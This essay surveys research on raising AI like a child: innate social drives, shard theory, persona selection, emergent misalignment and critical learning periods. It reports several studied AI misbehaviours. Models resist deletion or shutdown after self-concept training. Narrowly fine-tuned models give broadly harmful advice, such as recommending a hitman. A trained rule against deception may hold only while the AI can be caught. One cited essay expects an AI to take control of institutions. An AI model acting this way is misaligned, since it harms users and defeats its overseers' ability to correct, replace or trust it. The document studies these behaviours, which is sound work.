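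Psychologists have offered other explanations of the Wason result, including familiarity with rules about permission. Even if the cheater detectors exist, they would show only that people are born ready to reason about cheating. People could have that ability without being averse to cheating, and it would also help them cheat.

Alexander's explanation also fits the evidence poorly. In the peeking experiment with 372 children, older children were more likely to lie and to keep the lie going, so they do go back and look for exceptions, at least when it comes to lying. Yudkowsky suggested that people have an imperfect version of the "unless I get caught" clause, which shows when children test what they can get away with. He thought natural selection had mostly left the clause out because animals are not clever enough to use it well. For similar reasons, animals dislike rotten food rather than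 calculating how eating it would affect the number of their descendants.

Alexander's account is more interesting for AI because it doesn't require social drives. If developers trained a system while it was still too weak to fool them, it might learn a flat rule against deception and keep that rule after it became able to fool them. This would be a reason to teach values early, provided that later training never rewarded undetected deception and that the system had learned the flat rule rather than a narrower one. If developers catch every deception, "never deceive" and "never deceive if they can catch you" produce the same behaviour throughout training. Which rule the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to draw one lesson rather than another from the same data.

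Alexander later asked whether people's early rules stick because evolution made them stick or because learning in general works that way. Yudkowsky suggested that someone who expects an action to hurt stops trying it, and so never discovers that it has become safe. He offered to discuss whether this happens in AI, but Alexander moved on.

### What fits into 7.5 megabytes

If human morality depends on inherited machinery, the machinery must fit into the genome. Yudkowsky estimated how much room there is. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record:

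3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750 megabytes

He supposed that 90 per cent of this is junk and that 90 per cent of the remainder has nothing to do with wiring the brain:

750 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 megabytes

Both percentages are illustrative guesses. If half of the useful DNA helped to wire the brain, the answer would be 37.5 megabytes instead of 7.5, but the conclusion would hardly change. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, which even at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes, about 13 million times as much as 7.5 megabytes.

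Nearly all the detail in an adult's brain must therefore arise as the brain grows and learns. The inherited part still matters, because a short program can control a great deal. Yudkowsky described one way evolution could have produced empathy by adding just a few simple circuits to older machinery. People predict what others will do partly by pretending to be them. If the brain also lets them feel some of what the other person would feel, they will wince when a rock lands on somebody else's foot, and they will have a quick way to tell what others would like. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can yet explain how genes build those circuits.

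Steven Byrnes divides the brain in a similar way. In *Two Subsystems*, part of his series on AI that would work like a brain, he estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. A much smaller part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the innate drives. According to a comment on *The heritability of human values*, describing the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions.

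Alexander also asked whether an engineer could build a machine with the brain's size and structure, feed it what a child experiences, and get a child's morality. Yudkowsky replied that gradient descent on such data would not produce a human. Alexander then saw that he had conflated two kinds of learning. Evolution sets the brain's wiring rules and drives over many generations, and children learn the rest by a different and much faster method. AI training uses a single method for both at once.

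This contrast is slightly overstated. Developers choose each network's structure, training method and rewards after comparing many earlier models, which is a crude form of the search that Turing hoped would replace evolution. Post-training rewards are the nearest thing a network has to drives, and developers can make them favour kind replies. But these rewards stop when training ends, whereas a child's drives last for life.

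This also matters for the second premise, because lifelong drives offer another explanation for why adults' values are stable. Someone who feels bad whenever she hurts a friend gets the same lesson each time. Her kindness may last because the lesson keeps repeating, and learning it early may make little difference. A network that learned kindness just as early would have no such reminders and would need some other way to retain it.

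### Installing the drives first

Some researchers accept Yudkowsky's objection and conclude that developers should build the missing machinery. Byrnes sums up his version in a formula:

innate social instincts + life experience → pro-social goals and values

Upbringing works on humans partly because they have inborn social instincts, which a rock raised in a loving family would lack. Byrnes proposes working out how the human hypothalamus and brainstem produce sympathy and the wish for approval, then putting similar mechanisms into an AI's reward function. He would leave out others, such as those behind the lust for power and teenage rebellion. The AI would still differ from any human in its body, speed and experiences, so he warns that nobody could predict its behavior just from how people behave.

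Byrnes also worries about a version of the problem Alexander raised. People may follow norms partly because there is always a small chance that others will find them out. An AI powerful enough to rule out discovery might lose its reason for behaving well, even if its drives were accurate copies of human ones. Byrnes thinks pride in one's own honesty could survive without that chance, but only if the designers set the system up correctly.

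David Jilk and three colleagues recommended a similar order in 2017, first giving a brain-like AI basic drives that promote social interaction and then raising it among people. They suggested such drives may be necessary for developing intelligence as well as for making the system friendly. In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk argues for making the whole system as human-like as possible and rearing it "much like a human child, in a caring and supportive environment". He calls this a "devil you know" strategy, because people understand the moral development of children far better than that of an entirely alien design.

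Jilk expects the grown system to choose its own goals, as grown children do, and hopes that preserving humanity will be one of them. He also expects it to take some control over human institutions to prevent nuclear war and other disasters. Many people would count that outcome as a failure of alignment. One reader of the essay objected that a nearly human mind could be worse than an obviously foreign one, since small errors might produce something like a deluded or power-hungry person who thinks at great speed. Byrnes replied to Jilk that the next step should be to understand social instincts well enough to write them as source code, which nobody can do yet.

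*Bounded Alignment* (2025) recommends combining innate drives with early teaching. Developers would give AI agents innate traits that make them easier to align, and would teach them ethics from the beginning instead of after a base model exists. The paper also recommends that agents and humans be able to understand each other's minds.

Yoshida and Man (2024) built a very small version of an artificial social drive in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They based their simulation on experiments in which one capuchin monkey could pass food to another through a mesh. Each of the two simulated agents has an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a one-in-ten chance of dropping, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, either by eating food or by passing it to its partner.

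The possessor learns by reinforcement. Its drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the ideal level, and its reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next:

r = β(D before − D after)

In some versions the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose low energy counts as a drive of 1, the possessor is full, and the partner is hungry. Without the added term, the possessor earns nothing by feeding the partner. With it, feeding the partner lowers D from 0.5 to 0, so the possessor earns 0.5β. The researchers also varied whether the possessor could see how hungry its partner was.

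| Can the possessor see the partner's need? | Does that need add to its own drive? | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner needed it |

Yoshida and Man found that the added term was also needed in two larger simulations, in which the agents had to fetch food and carry it to each other. This result is nearly inevitable, as their analysis of the first simulation indicates, because an agent whose reward depends only on its own energy gains nothing by sharing. The simulations are therefore more useful as an illustration than as a test. They separate knowing that someone is in need from having a reason to help, and a language model could know a great deal about people's needs without having a reason to help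 them. However, unlike the simulated agents, a language model has examples to imitate, because it has been trained on many accounts of people helping each other.

### Values from simple rewards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, the main proponents of shard theory, think Yudkowsky overestimates how much of human morality is inborn. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains the theory with an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards.

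Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* supports this by arguing that there is a limit to what genes can specify. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree in a trained network, because each network stores the concept in its own way. The concept of death would be hard for genes to locate for a similar reason, since a child learns it and it probably forms in no predictable place in the brain. Turner infers that genes cannot contain an instruction to be afraid whenever that concept is active, and can only specify cruder things from which the fear of death must somehow develop.

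Pope applied this to AI in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. He said that people learn mainly by predicting their sensory input, and to a lesser extent from reward, and that language models learn in much the same way. The remaining difference, in timing, could also shrink. Pope welcomed an experiment that brought human preferences into pretraining, because human reward circuitry operates throughout life and it would be absurd for it to start working only after childhood in a biological organism.

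He also defended copying the human process when nobody fully understands its product. A printed photograph of a painting would match its appearance more exactly than a hand-painted copy, but the hand-painted copy would be closer if texture or smell turned out to matter. People cannot list everything that matters about human values, so Pope would rather repeat the process that formed them. This is a good reason for imitating upbringing, provided that developers know which parts of the process produce those values, just as a painter would need the right materials to reproduce the texture.

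If shard theory is right, it weakens the detached lever argument considerably. Children would not need to inherit a list of moral parts, because a general learning method and some crude rewards could build those parts during childhood. But the theory still needs an explanation of why a smile is rewarding. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) raises this question about the wish for social acceptance. A baby might learn to value friendly faces because they tend to appear with food, or the wish might be as innate as imprinting in young birds. If it is innate, shard theory still relies on social instincts, and developers who left them out would copy only part of the process.

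The same work shows that Turner's limit is not absolute. It reports a proof of concept in which a newly trained network contained high-level concepts that its designers had specified beforehand, even though the network could learn from different kinds of input. An innate signal might therefore be able to connect to a learned concept, at least in an artificial system.

*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory. If everyone inherited the same few crude rewards, it would be hard to explain why genetic differences contribute to differences in values. Defenders can answer that the rewards vary between people, and that a slight inherited difference in how pleasant company feels could grow into a large difference in adult values. The tame foxes suggest that inherited social dispositions can vary. But if small changes in reward produce different adults,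 the choice of reward matters more, and developers who use rewards quite unlike human ones cannot expect human values to follow.

### Human patterns without human drives

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, while the AI in his 2008 essay could have any design and any goal. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the data and training procedure will matter more than the hardware, the learning algorithm or the network's architecture. He concludes that alignment researchers should try to be good parents. He accepts that even large base models seem rather alien, but expects that minds which work well will tend to form similar concepts, and eventually similar values, because large-scale cooperation requires them. He doesn't rely on this happening in time, because an AI could become powerful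 before it becomes wise, and later regret having killed people.

In the comments, Byrnes objected that Viteri had left out the AI's own nature. A program that wanders around a family home until it finds a chess set, then plays itself for ten years, has a child's surroundings without having a child's experiences. Children play with each other because they have a drive to play. An AI would need such a drive to have the same experiences, so its designers would have to supply part of its nature.

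He also argued that learning to predict speech would not teach an AI to speak for itself. If a mother says "How are", an AI that has learned to continue what it hears will produce "you doing, my sweet child?", which is her part of the conversation. It will predict that other people say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry, but it will not say so because of any hunger of its own. If the designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what others do. Viteri answered that developers could instead have the model record its observations, write down its own state and choose actions. This is possible, but another commenter objected that the easiest way for such a system to make its surroundings more predictable might be to break its own sensors.

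Byrnes allowed that an AI trained to imitate many human children might behave like a child. He called this "not a crazy hypothesis", but distinguished it from raising a single AI as a child. It is the more relevant hypothesis for language models, because pretraining is large-scale imitation of human text. Pretraining gives them patterns of sympathy, loyalty and guilt that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to follow. Yudkowsky was probably right that nobody can raise an arbitrary program into a good person, but a text-trained model has already learned these human patterns.

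The human patterns that a model learns include bad ones, such as the resentment and revenge found in many novels and forums. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 whether programmers would really write the code for a sullen teenage AI that plots against them, but a model can learn such behavior from text without anyone coding it. Kutasov and colleagues suggested a similar source for misconduct in a Claude model, which they traced to stories about AI in its pretraining data. Which pattern appears depends largely on the persona, the character that the model is portraying at the time.

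Whether learned patterns can replace drives depends on what the model is doing. In ordinary use, the model's weights are fixed and it receives no reward, so learned patterns may be enough. A model that has learned how a considerate person acts can act that way without feeling anything.

The lack of a drive matters during further training. Suppose that a child and a model each discover that cheating on a test wins a prize. A child with an ordinary sense of shame also feels bad, which works against the habit, while the model gets only the prize. The model may be able to describe guilt movingly, but the description doesn't change its weights unless the developer scores it. Learned honesty can still protect the model in one way, by making it unlikely to try cheating, since reinforcement learning cannot directly strengthen an action that the model never takes. The model would then be like Alexander's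 five-year-old, who keeps his rule because he never tests it. This protection would work only if the honest habit was already strong when the training that rewards cheating began, which is a reason to teach values early even to a learner with no drives.

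## Who is being raised when a network learns to predict text

A habit of honesty can protect a model during later training only if it belongs to the character the model is portraying at the time. This problem does not arise with children. When a father praises his six-year-old daughter for admitting she broke a window, he is praising her for something she did, and she will be the same person when she fills in a tax return at forty. A model in pretraining, by contrast, predicts the words of millions of authors and does nothing that anyone could praise or correct.

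### Prediction without action

Suppose the training text contains a quarrel between a landlord and a tenant. The model predicts both characters' lines, and gradient descent adjusts the same weights for both. If the model expects the tenant to lie and the tenant tells the truth, the adjustment corrects a prediction about the tenant, not a lie by the model. The prediction also doesn't affect the next token, which comes from the document. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that a model in this position has no incentive to recognise its own output or anticipate that output's effects.

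They tested whether post-training changes this. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model read its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. The post-trained version predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers, while the base version was about equally confident whoever had written them. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base model showed essentially no difference. The difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turns, and spread to other text after preference tuning.

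This is modest self-recognition. Part of it may arise simply because unsurprising text makes a model's next predictions more confident, which also happens in base models. But the result suggests that a model starts to treat one voice differently from the rest during post-training.

The word "I" has a similar history. In pretraining text, it generally means whoever wrote the sentence. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched the training text of two model families for sentences in which an AI describes itself. The standard denial of consciousness was almost missing from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning dialogues. Even after fine-tuning, a model that was supposed to write its own diary described an ordinary human day. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger assistants may differ.

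This weakens an important part of the analogy. A child's knowledge and conscience belong to one person, which is part of why learning them together might link them. A base model uses the same abilities for every character it can portray, but the characters' values differ. For example, it can use the same knowledge of chemistry to write a careful pharmacist and a poisoner in a thriller.

### The persona selection model

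If pretraining produces a cast of characters, post-training has to produce the assistant from it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that post-training picks out and refines a character that the model could already portray. They claim no originality for the idea, which several earlier writers had discussed. The more formal statement in *the persona selection model*, the forum version of their essay, treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. In the notation of probability,

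P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Here c is a possible character, x is a prompt, and y is the reply that training reinforces. Training raises the probability of characters who would probably have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others.

For illustration, suppose a model initially assigns a 0.1 per cent probability to the assistant being a malicious programmer, 9.9 per cent to a careless one and 90 per cent to a careful one. The malicious programmer leaves a security hole in 90 per cent of tasks, the careless one in 30 per cent and the careful one in 1 per cent. After one training example with a hole in it, the probability of malice is only about 2 per cent, and carelessness is by far the most likely explanation. The probability of malice rises to 71 per cent after five such examples and over 99 per cent after ten, because each example triples the odds of malice against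 carelessness.

On this account, the assistant's character depends on both what the speaker in an example does and what the example implies about the speaker. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act. Developers can use this distinction by requesting insecure code in the prompt, so that writing it no longer implies malice. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

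The account also explains some odd generalisations. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Researchers trained another model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so.

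### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The most striking evidence for persona selection is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20 per cent of the time. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it recommended hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

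In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, which persona selection would predict. They also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made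 the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the damage quickly, reducing the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code. This is easier to explain if the earlier training had switched the model to another character than if it had destroyed the model's good one. But the reversal may be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests, but the model still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the original bad examples.

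Another line of work measures character traits as directions in a network's activity. Chen and colleagues (2025) called these directions persona vectors and found them for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. If v is such a direction, with length 1, and h is the average activity on a set of prompts, the shift that training causes is

(h after − h before) · v

A positive result means training moved the model towards the trait. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, this shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model later showed. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed checking training data against the vectors before using it. Marks and colleagues add that prompts and training examples change a trait through the same vectors, which supports the idea that training selects a character much as a prompt does.

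*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the bad character exists before the bad training. A 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the described speaker. These differences largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects, including code and extreme sports. Blocking the shared part during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent.

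This is good evidence that the structure already existed, but the model had been through post-training, so the structure may not date from pretraining. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the cut to zero less impressive. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, the teaching version produced slightly more misaligned answers, if anything. The control result that best supports persona selection may therefore not hold for every model.

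*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in pretraining text. The researchers found features that control misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that matched those features. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These matches show which text the features respond to, but only training a model without such stories could show whether the stories created the features.

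*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It suggests repeating the training with an added objective that preserves the base model's responses for each character. If the assistant still behaved badly, a switch of character would be enough to explain the misconduct.

### How complete the account is

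One commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that if GPT-4o had stayed friendly after training on insecure code, the theory's supporters could have explained that just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless. One of the essay's writers replied that the training examples look deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of them give everyone full access to a file for no reason.

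The example of the invented programmers suggests that both had a point. A single security hole is weak evidence of malice, but an unbroken series is strong evidence, because a careless programmer would sometimes write secure code. The same reasoning would make malice practically certain long before the six-thousandth example, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. This does not refute the theory, since a malicious character can also give harmless answers, but it shows that the theory only loosely constrains how often harmful answers should appear. The commenter was right to ask for more predictions made in advance.

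Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. On one view they discuss, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep a user engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal.

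A test with coin flips counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. In one prompt, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its task would be a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, then started to report the result. Claude continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model gave the outcome the assistant prefers about 50 per cent of the time. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's voice. They may have spread to other characters, or the network as a whole may have acquired them.

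In the second case, post-training would have done more than select a character, and the developer would be closer to raising a single agent. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could make this more likely. They find the theory a useful guide to present models, and under it upbringing would have a narrower role than the analogy with children suggests. Good stories in pretraining would supply role models, and post-training would determine which of them the assistant resembles.

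### Knowing, portraying and acting well

A model could learn at least three things from moral text. It could learn what is right, well enough to tell which of two acts most people would condemn. It could learn to portray a good character when a prompt calls for one. Or it could become disposed to act well when the prompt doesn't indicate what kind of character to be. A developer can test these separately by asking the model for a moral judgement, asking it to write as an honest accountant, and giving it a bookkeeping task in which cheating would give it an advantage, without mentioning honesty.

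Ordinary pretraining teaches much of the first two. It even teaches moral knowledge through bad characters, because predicting what a con man will say requires some idea of what his victims would object to. The default is harder to teach, since it depends on which character the model adopts when it isn't told which one to play.

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and reduced guilt, seems to show that a person can know what is right without being motivated to do it. According to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others in what they would choose to do in a moral dilemma, but not in what they judge to be right. The usual explanation, according to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, is that they can tell right from wrong but have too little motivation to act on it.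 The paper cites evidence that they find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do.

Other studies suggest that the knowledge is impaired too. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention, a distinction most children can make by the age of four. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affect judgements about frightening other people, and argues that standard dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an American survey in which some participants gave their own view of an act and others said how they thought society would view it. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic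 traits differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of society's.

Psychopathy is therefore a less clear example of moral knowledge without motivation than it first appears. Some moral knowledge may depend on feeling, at least in humans. But the evidence suggests that a person can know a lot about right and wrong without being much moved by it, so a model's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how it will act.

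Language models provide a cleaner separation, though in a case that is not about morality. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, all written as either a person who feels incapable or a person who feels capable. When the models had to answer factual questions, both kinds got about the same number right. When "I don't know" was also an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones on questions that both could answer. The training changed how the models used their knowledge but left the knowledge nearly intact.

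The comparison with psychopathy is also limited, because a psychopath who knows that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway is one person with settled aims. A base model will write a fraudster's letter or the victim's reply equally readily, depending on the prompt, so it isn't overriding its conscience when it writes the fraudster's letter. It needs a default character before that default can be good or bad.

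### One narrator for the whole corpus

Model raising is meant to supply this character. The narrator that Aydin and colleagues propose is supposed to become a hub for the model's skills, knowledge and values, but it might become only an unusually common voice in the mixture.

The simplest version of the idea, putting a sentence such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" at the top of each text, would probably have little effect. If the sentence has 12 tokens and the chapter after it has 2,000, the narrator's words make up 0.6 per cent of the text. A model would soon learn to predict such a stock opening, and after that it would learn almost entirely from Melville's words. A narrator who comments throughout and says something different each time would have much more effect.

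Persona selection gives some support to this fuller version. If the narrator appears in every document, it should start post-training as a very probable candidate for the assistant, and villains should start as less probable ones. But contrary evidence may soon outweigh this advantage. In the case of the programmers, making the malicious one a hundred times rarer would delay the switch to malice by only four or five examples, because each example triples the odds. Real networks do not update this exactly, so the arithmetic is a reason for caution but does not predict how many examples a real network would need.

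Wu and colleagues came fairly close to testing whether the first person matters. They trained models on the same sentences presented in four ways: as replies the model gives in conversation, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as a thought record the model keeps about itself, and as sample answers on a worksheet for therapy patients. They then measured how much more often each model chose questionnaire answers that fitted the trained belief, on kinds of question it had not been trained on. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the increases were 22.0, 16.5, 13.8 and 11.2 percentage points, in that order. Two other models showed much the same pattern.

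The thought record was in the first person but had less effect than the report about Sam, so Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of the model's own replies to their role in the conversation rather than to grammatical person. This weakens the case for the first-person corpus, because pretraining text has no turns that belong to the model, and a narrator's diary would be more like the thought record.

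Other results are more encouraging for model raising. All four presentations had a substantial effect, so text does not have to be the model's own reply to shape its character. Consistency also helped, since replacing some replies with ones written from a different belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral ones. This fits the claim that a model learns more from a single coherent voice than from a mixture. However, these models had already been post-trained and had an assistant character to modify, and the beliefs concerned self-worth rather than ethics. A model that starts from random weights might respond differently.

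A strong "I" could also have unwanted effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned that "I" meant their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Although the dialogues expressed no wishes or value judgements, models that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and models that identified with the running process were 52 points more likely to refuse to let it end. They mostly did not become more protective of anything else.

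Anyone who builds a corpus around a continuing narrator would therefore have to decide what the narrator is and how it regards its own ending. A narrator who remembers a childhood and a grandfather would bring human assumptions about identity and death, which could make the model harder to correct or replace even if the narrator were kind.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A full model-raising corpus would change too much at once to show whether the narrator matters. A better test would keep the moral commentary the same and change only who gives it. Researchers could train five models from scratch on the same underlying documents, in the same order and with the same learning rates.

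| Model | Who comments on the documents | Grammatical person |
|---|---|---|
| A | One narrator throughout | First |
| B | One named narrator throughout | Third |
| C | A different narrator for each document | First |
| D | A different named narrator for each document | Third |
| E | Nobody (neutral text of equal length) | None |

A difference between A and B would show the effect of using the first person, and a difference between A and C would show the effect of having a single character. If A through D all did better than E, and about equally well, the improvement would come from the commentary, whoever gave it.

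The researchers would test each base model's moral knowledge, its ability to portray good characters, and its default conduct when the prompt specifies no character. They would then give all five models the same post-training and repeat the tests. Next, they would fine-tune each model on insecure code and count how many examples it took to produce misaligned answers to unrelated questions. If the hub theory is right, A should have the best default conduct and take the most examples to become misaligned, though it might score no higher than the others on knowledge and portrayal.

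The claim that the narrator ties skills to values needs a further test. Researchers could find the direction in each network that corresponds to its good character, suppress it, and measure performance in mathematics and coding. If the skills depend on the narrator, suppressing that direction should reduce performance more in A than in C. If A still coded well without its narrator, an attacker could presumably remove the values and keep the skills.

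A null result in a very small model would prove little, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no self-recognition in models of about 2 billion parameters, and Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent from weaker models. Tice and colleagues have trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to compare different corpora, and five runs of that size would be a reasonable start. If C turned out as well as A, developers could add moral commentary to their training text without giving the model a single narrator.

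## When early training lasts in neural networks

Moral commentary in a training corpus can shape the finished model only if its effect survives later training. Gradient descent has no rule that gives early lessons the deepest effect, although advocates of raising AI expect this and human sensitive periods make it plausible. Each step changes the current weights, and the formula has no term for a lesson's age. If an early lesson lasts, something other than its age must be preserving it.

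### Two toy models

Take a model with a single weight, w, whose output is simply w. Training first teaches it the value 1 and later the value 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient in the later phase is w itself, so a step size of 0.05 gives

w′ = w − 0.05w = 0.95w

After t steps, 0.95ᵗ of the lesson is left. That is 60 per cent after 10 steps, 8 per cent after 50 and 0.6 per cent after 100.

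Teaching the first lesson for longer hardly helps. A hundred steps raise the weight from 0 to 0.994 and ten thousand raise it to 1, but in both cases a hundred contrary steps then reduce it to about 0.006. Ten steps of the lesson at the very end do far better, raising the weight from 0 to 0.40.

Now suppose that every tenth step of the later phase teaches 1 again. The weight settles into a cycle between about 0.08 and 0.12, close to the fraction of steps that teach 1. It reaches the same cycle whether it started at 1 or at 0, so the early training makes no difference in the long run. When the later phase stops teaching 1, the weight decays at the same rate as before and falls below 0.001 within a hundred steps.

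A second weight changes the picture. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the input. The update for each weight is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ − 0.05 (output − target) xᵢ

Suppose the early lesson sets w₂ to 1, and x₂ is 0 in all the later data. Because later training doesn't overlap with the lesson, every update to w₂ is zero, and the lesson stays intact however long training continues.

When a later input partly overlaps with the lesson's input, part of the lesson survives. The two inputs can be drawn as arrows of length 1, with c as the cosine of the angle between them. If the weights started at zero and later training reduces the response to the later input to zero, the network keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its learned response to the lesson's input. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 75 per cent of the lesson, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19 per cent.

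By this reasoning, a lesson about honesty should survive training on a large amount of text about French cooking better than a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewards flattery. Real training erases more of the early lesson than the toy model does, for two reasons. Varied data change the weights in many directions, so less of the lesson is left intact. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that the data never affected would lose about 63 per cent of its value in 10,000 steps.

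### Early damage in deep networks

The toy models have no depth. A deep network passes its input through successive layers of weights, so how much one weight changes in training depends on the others. If the output is the product of two weights, a and b, the gradient for a is the error multiplied by b, so a barely changes while b is near zero. Early training can therefore affect how easily the network learns later, even after the network has lost what it first learned.

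Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for lasting effects of early training by imitating childhood cataracts, which can leave an eye with poor sight even after surgery. They trained a network to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes. For the first part of training, they blurred each image by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the data), as many as a network trained only on sharp images received.

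If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. In another experiment, the researchers blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The damage was greatest around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase of rapid learning, and blurring late in training did little or no harm. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared with a constant learning rate, so smaller steps late in training cannot fully explain it.

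Achille and colleagues also measured how much the network's output changed when they changed its weights slightly. This sensitivity rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the harm from blurring followed much the same curve. Networks that saw blurred images for too long came to rely on their upper layers and did not return to relying on the middle layers once the images were sharp.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar effects in networks simple enough to analyse with equations. In one experiment, a network had two parallel pathways, like two eyes. When the researchers stopped one pathway from learning for the first 150 epochs, the other learned the whole task, and the imbalance was permanent. The same interruption starting at epoch 750 made almost no difference. The network as a whole learned the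 same task in both cases. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the effect to a winner-take-all contest that follows an artificial defect in half the network.

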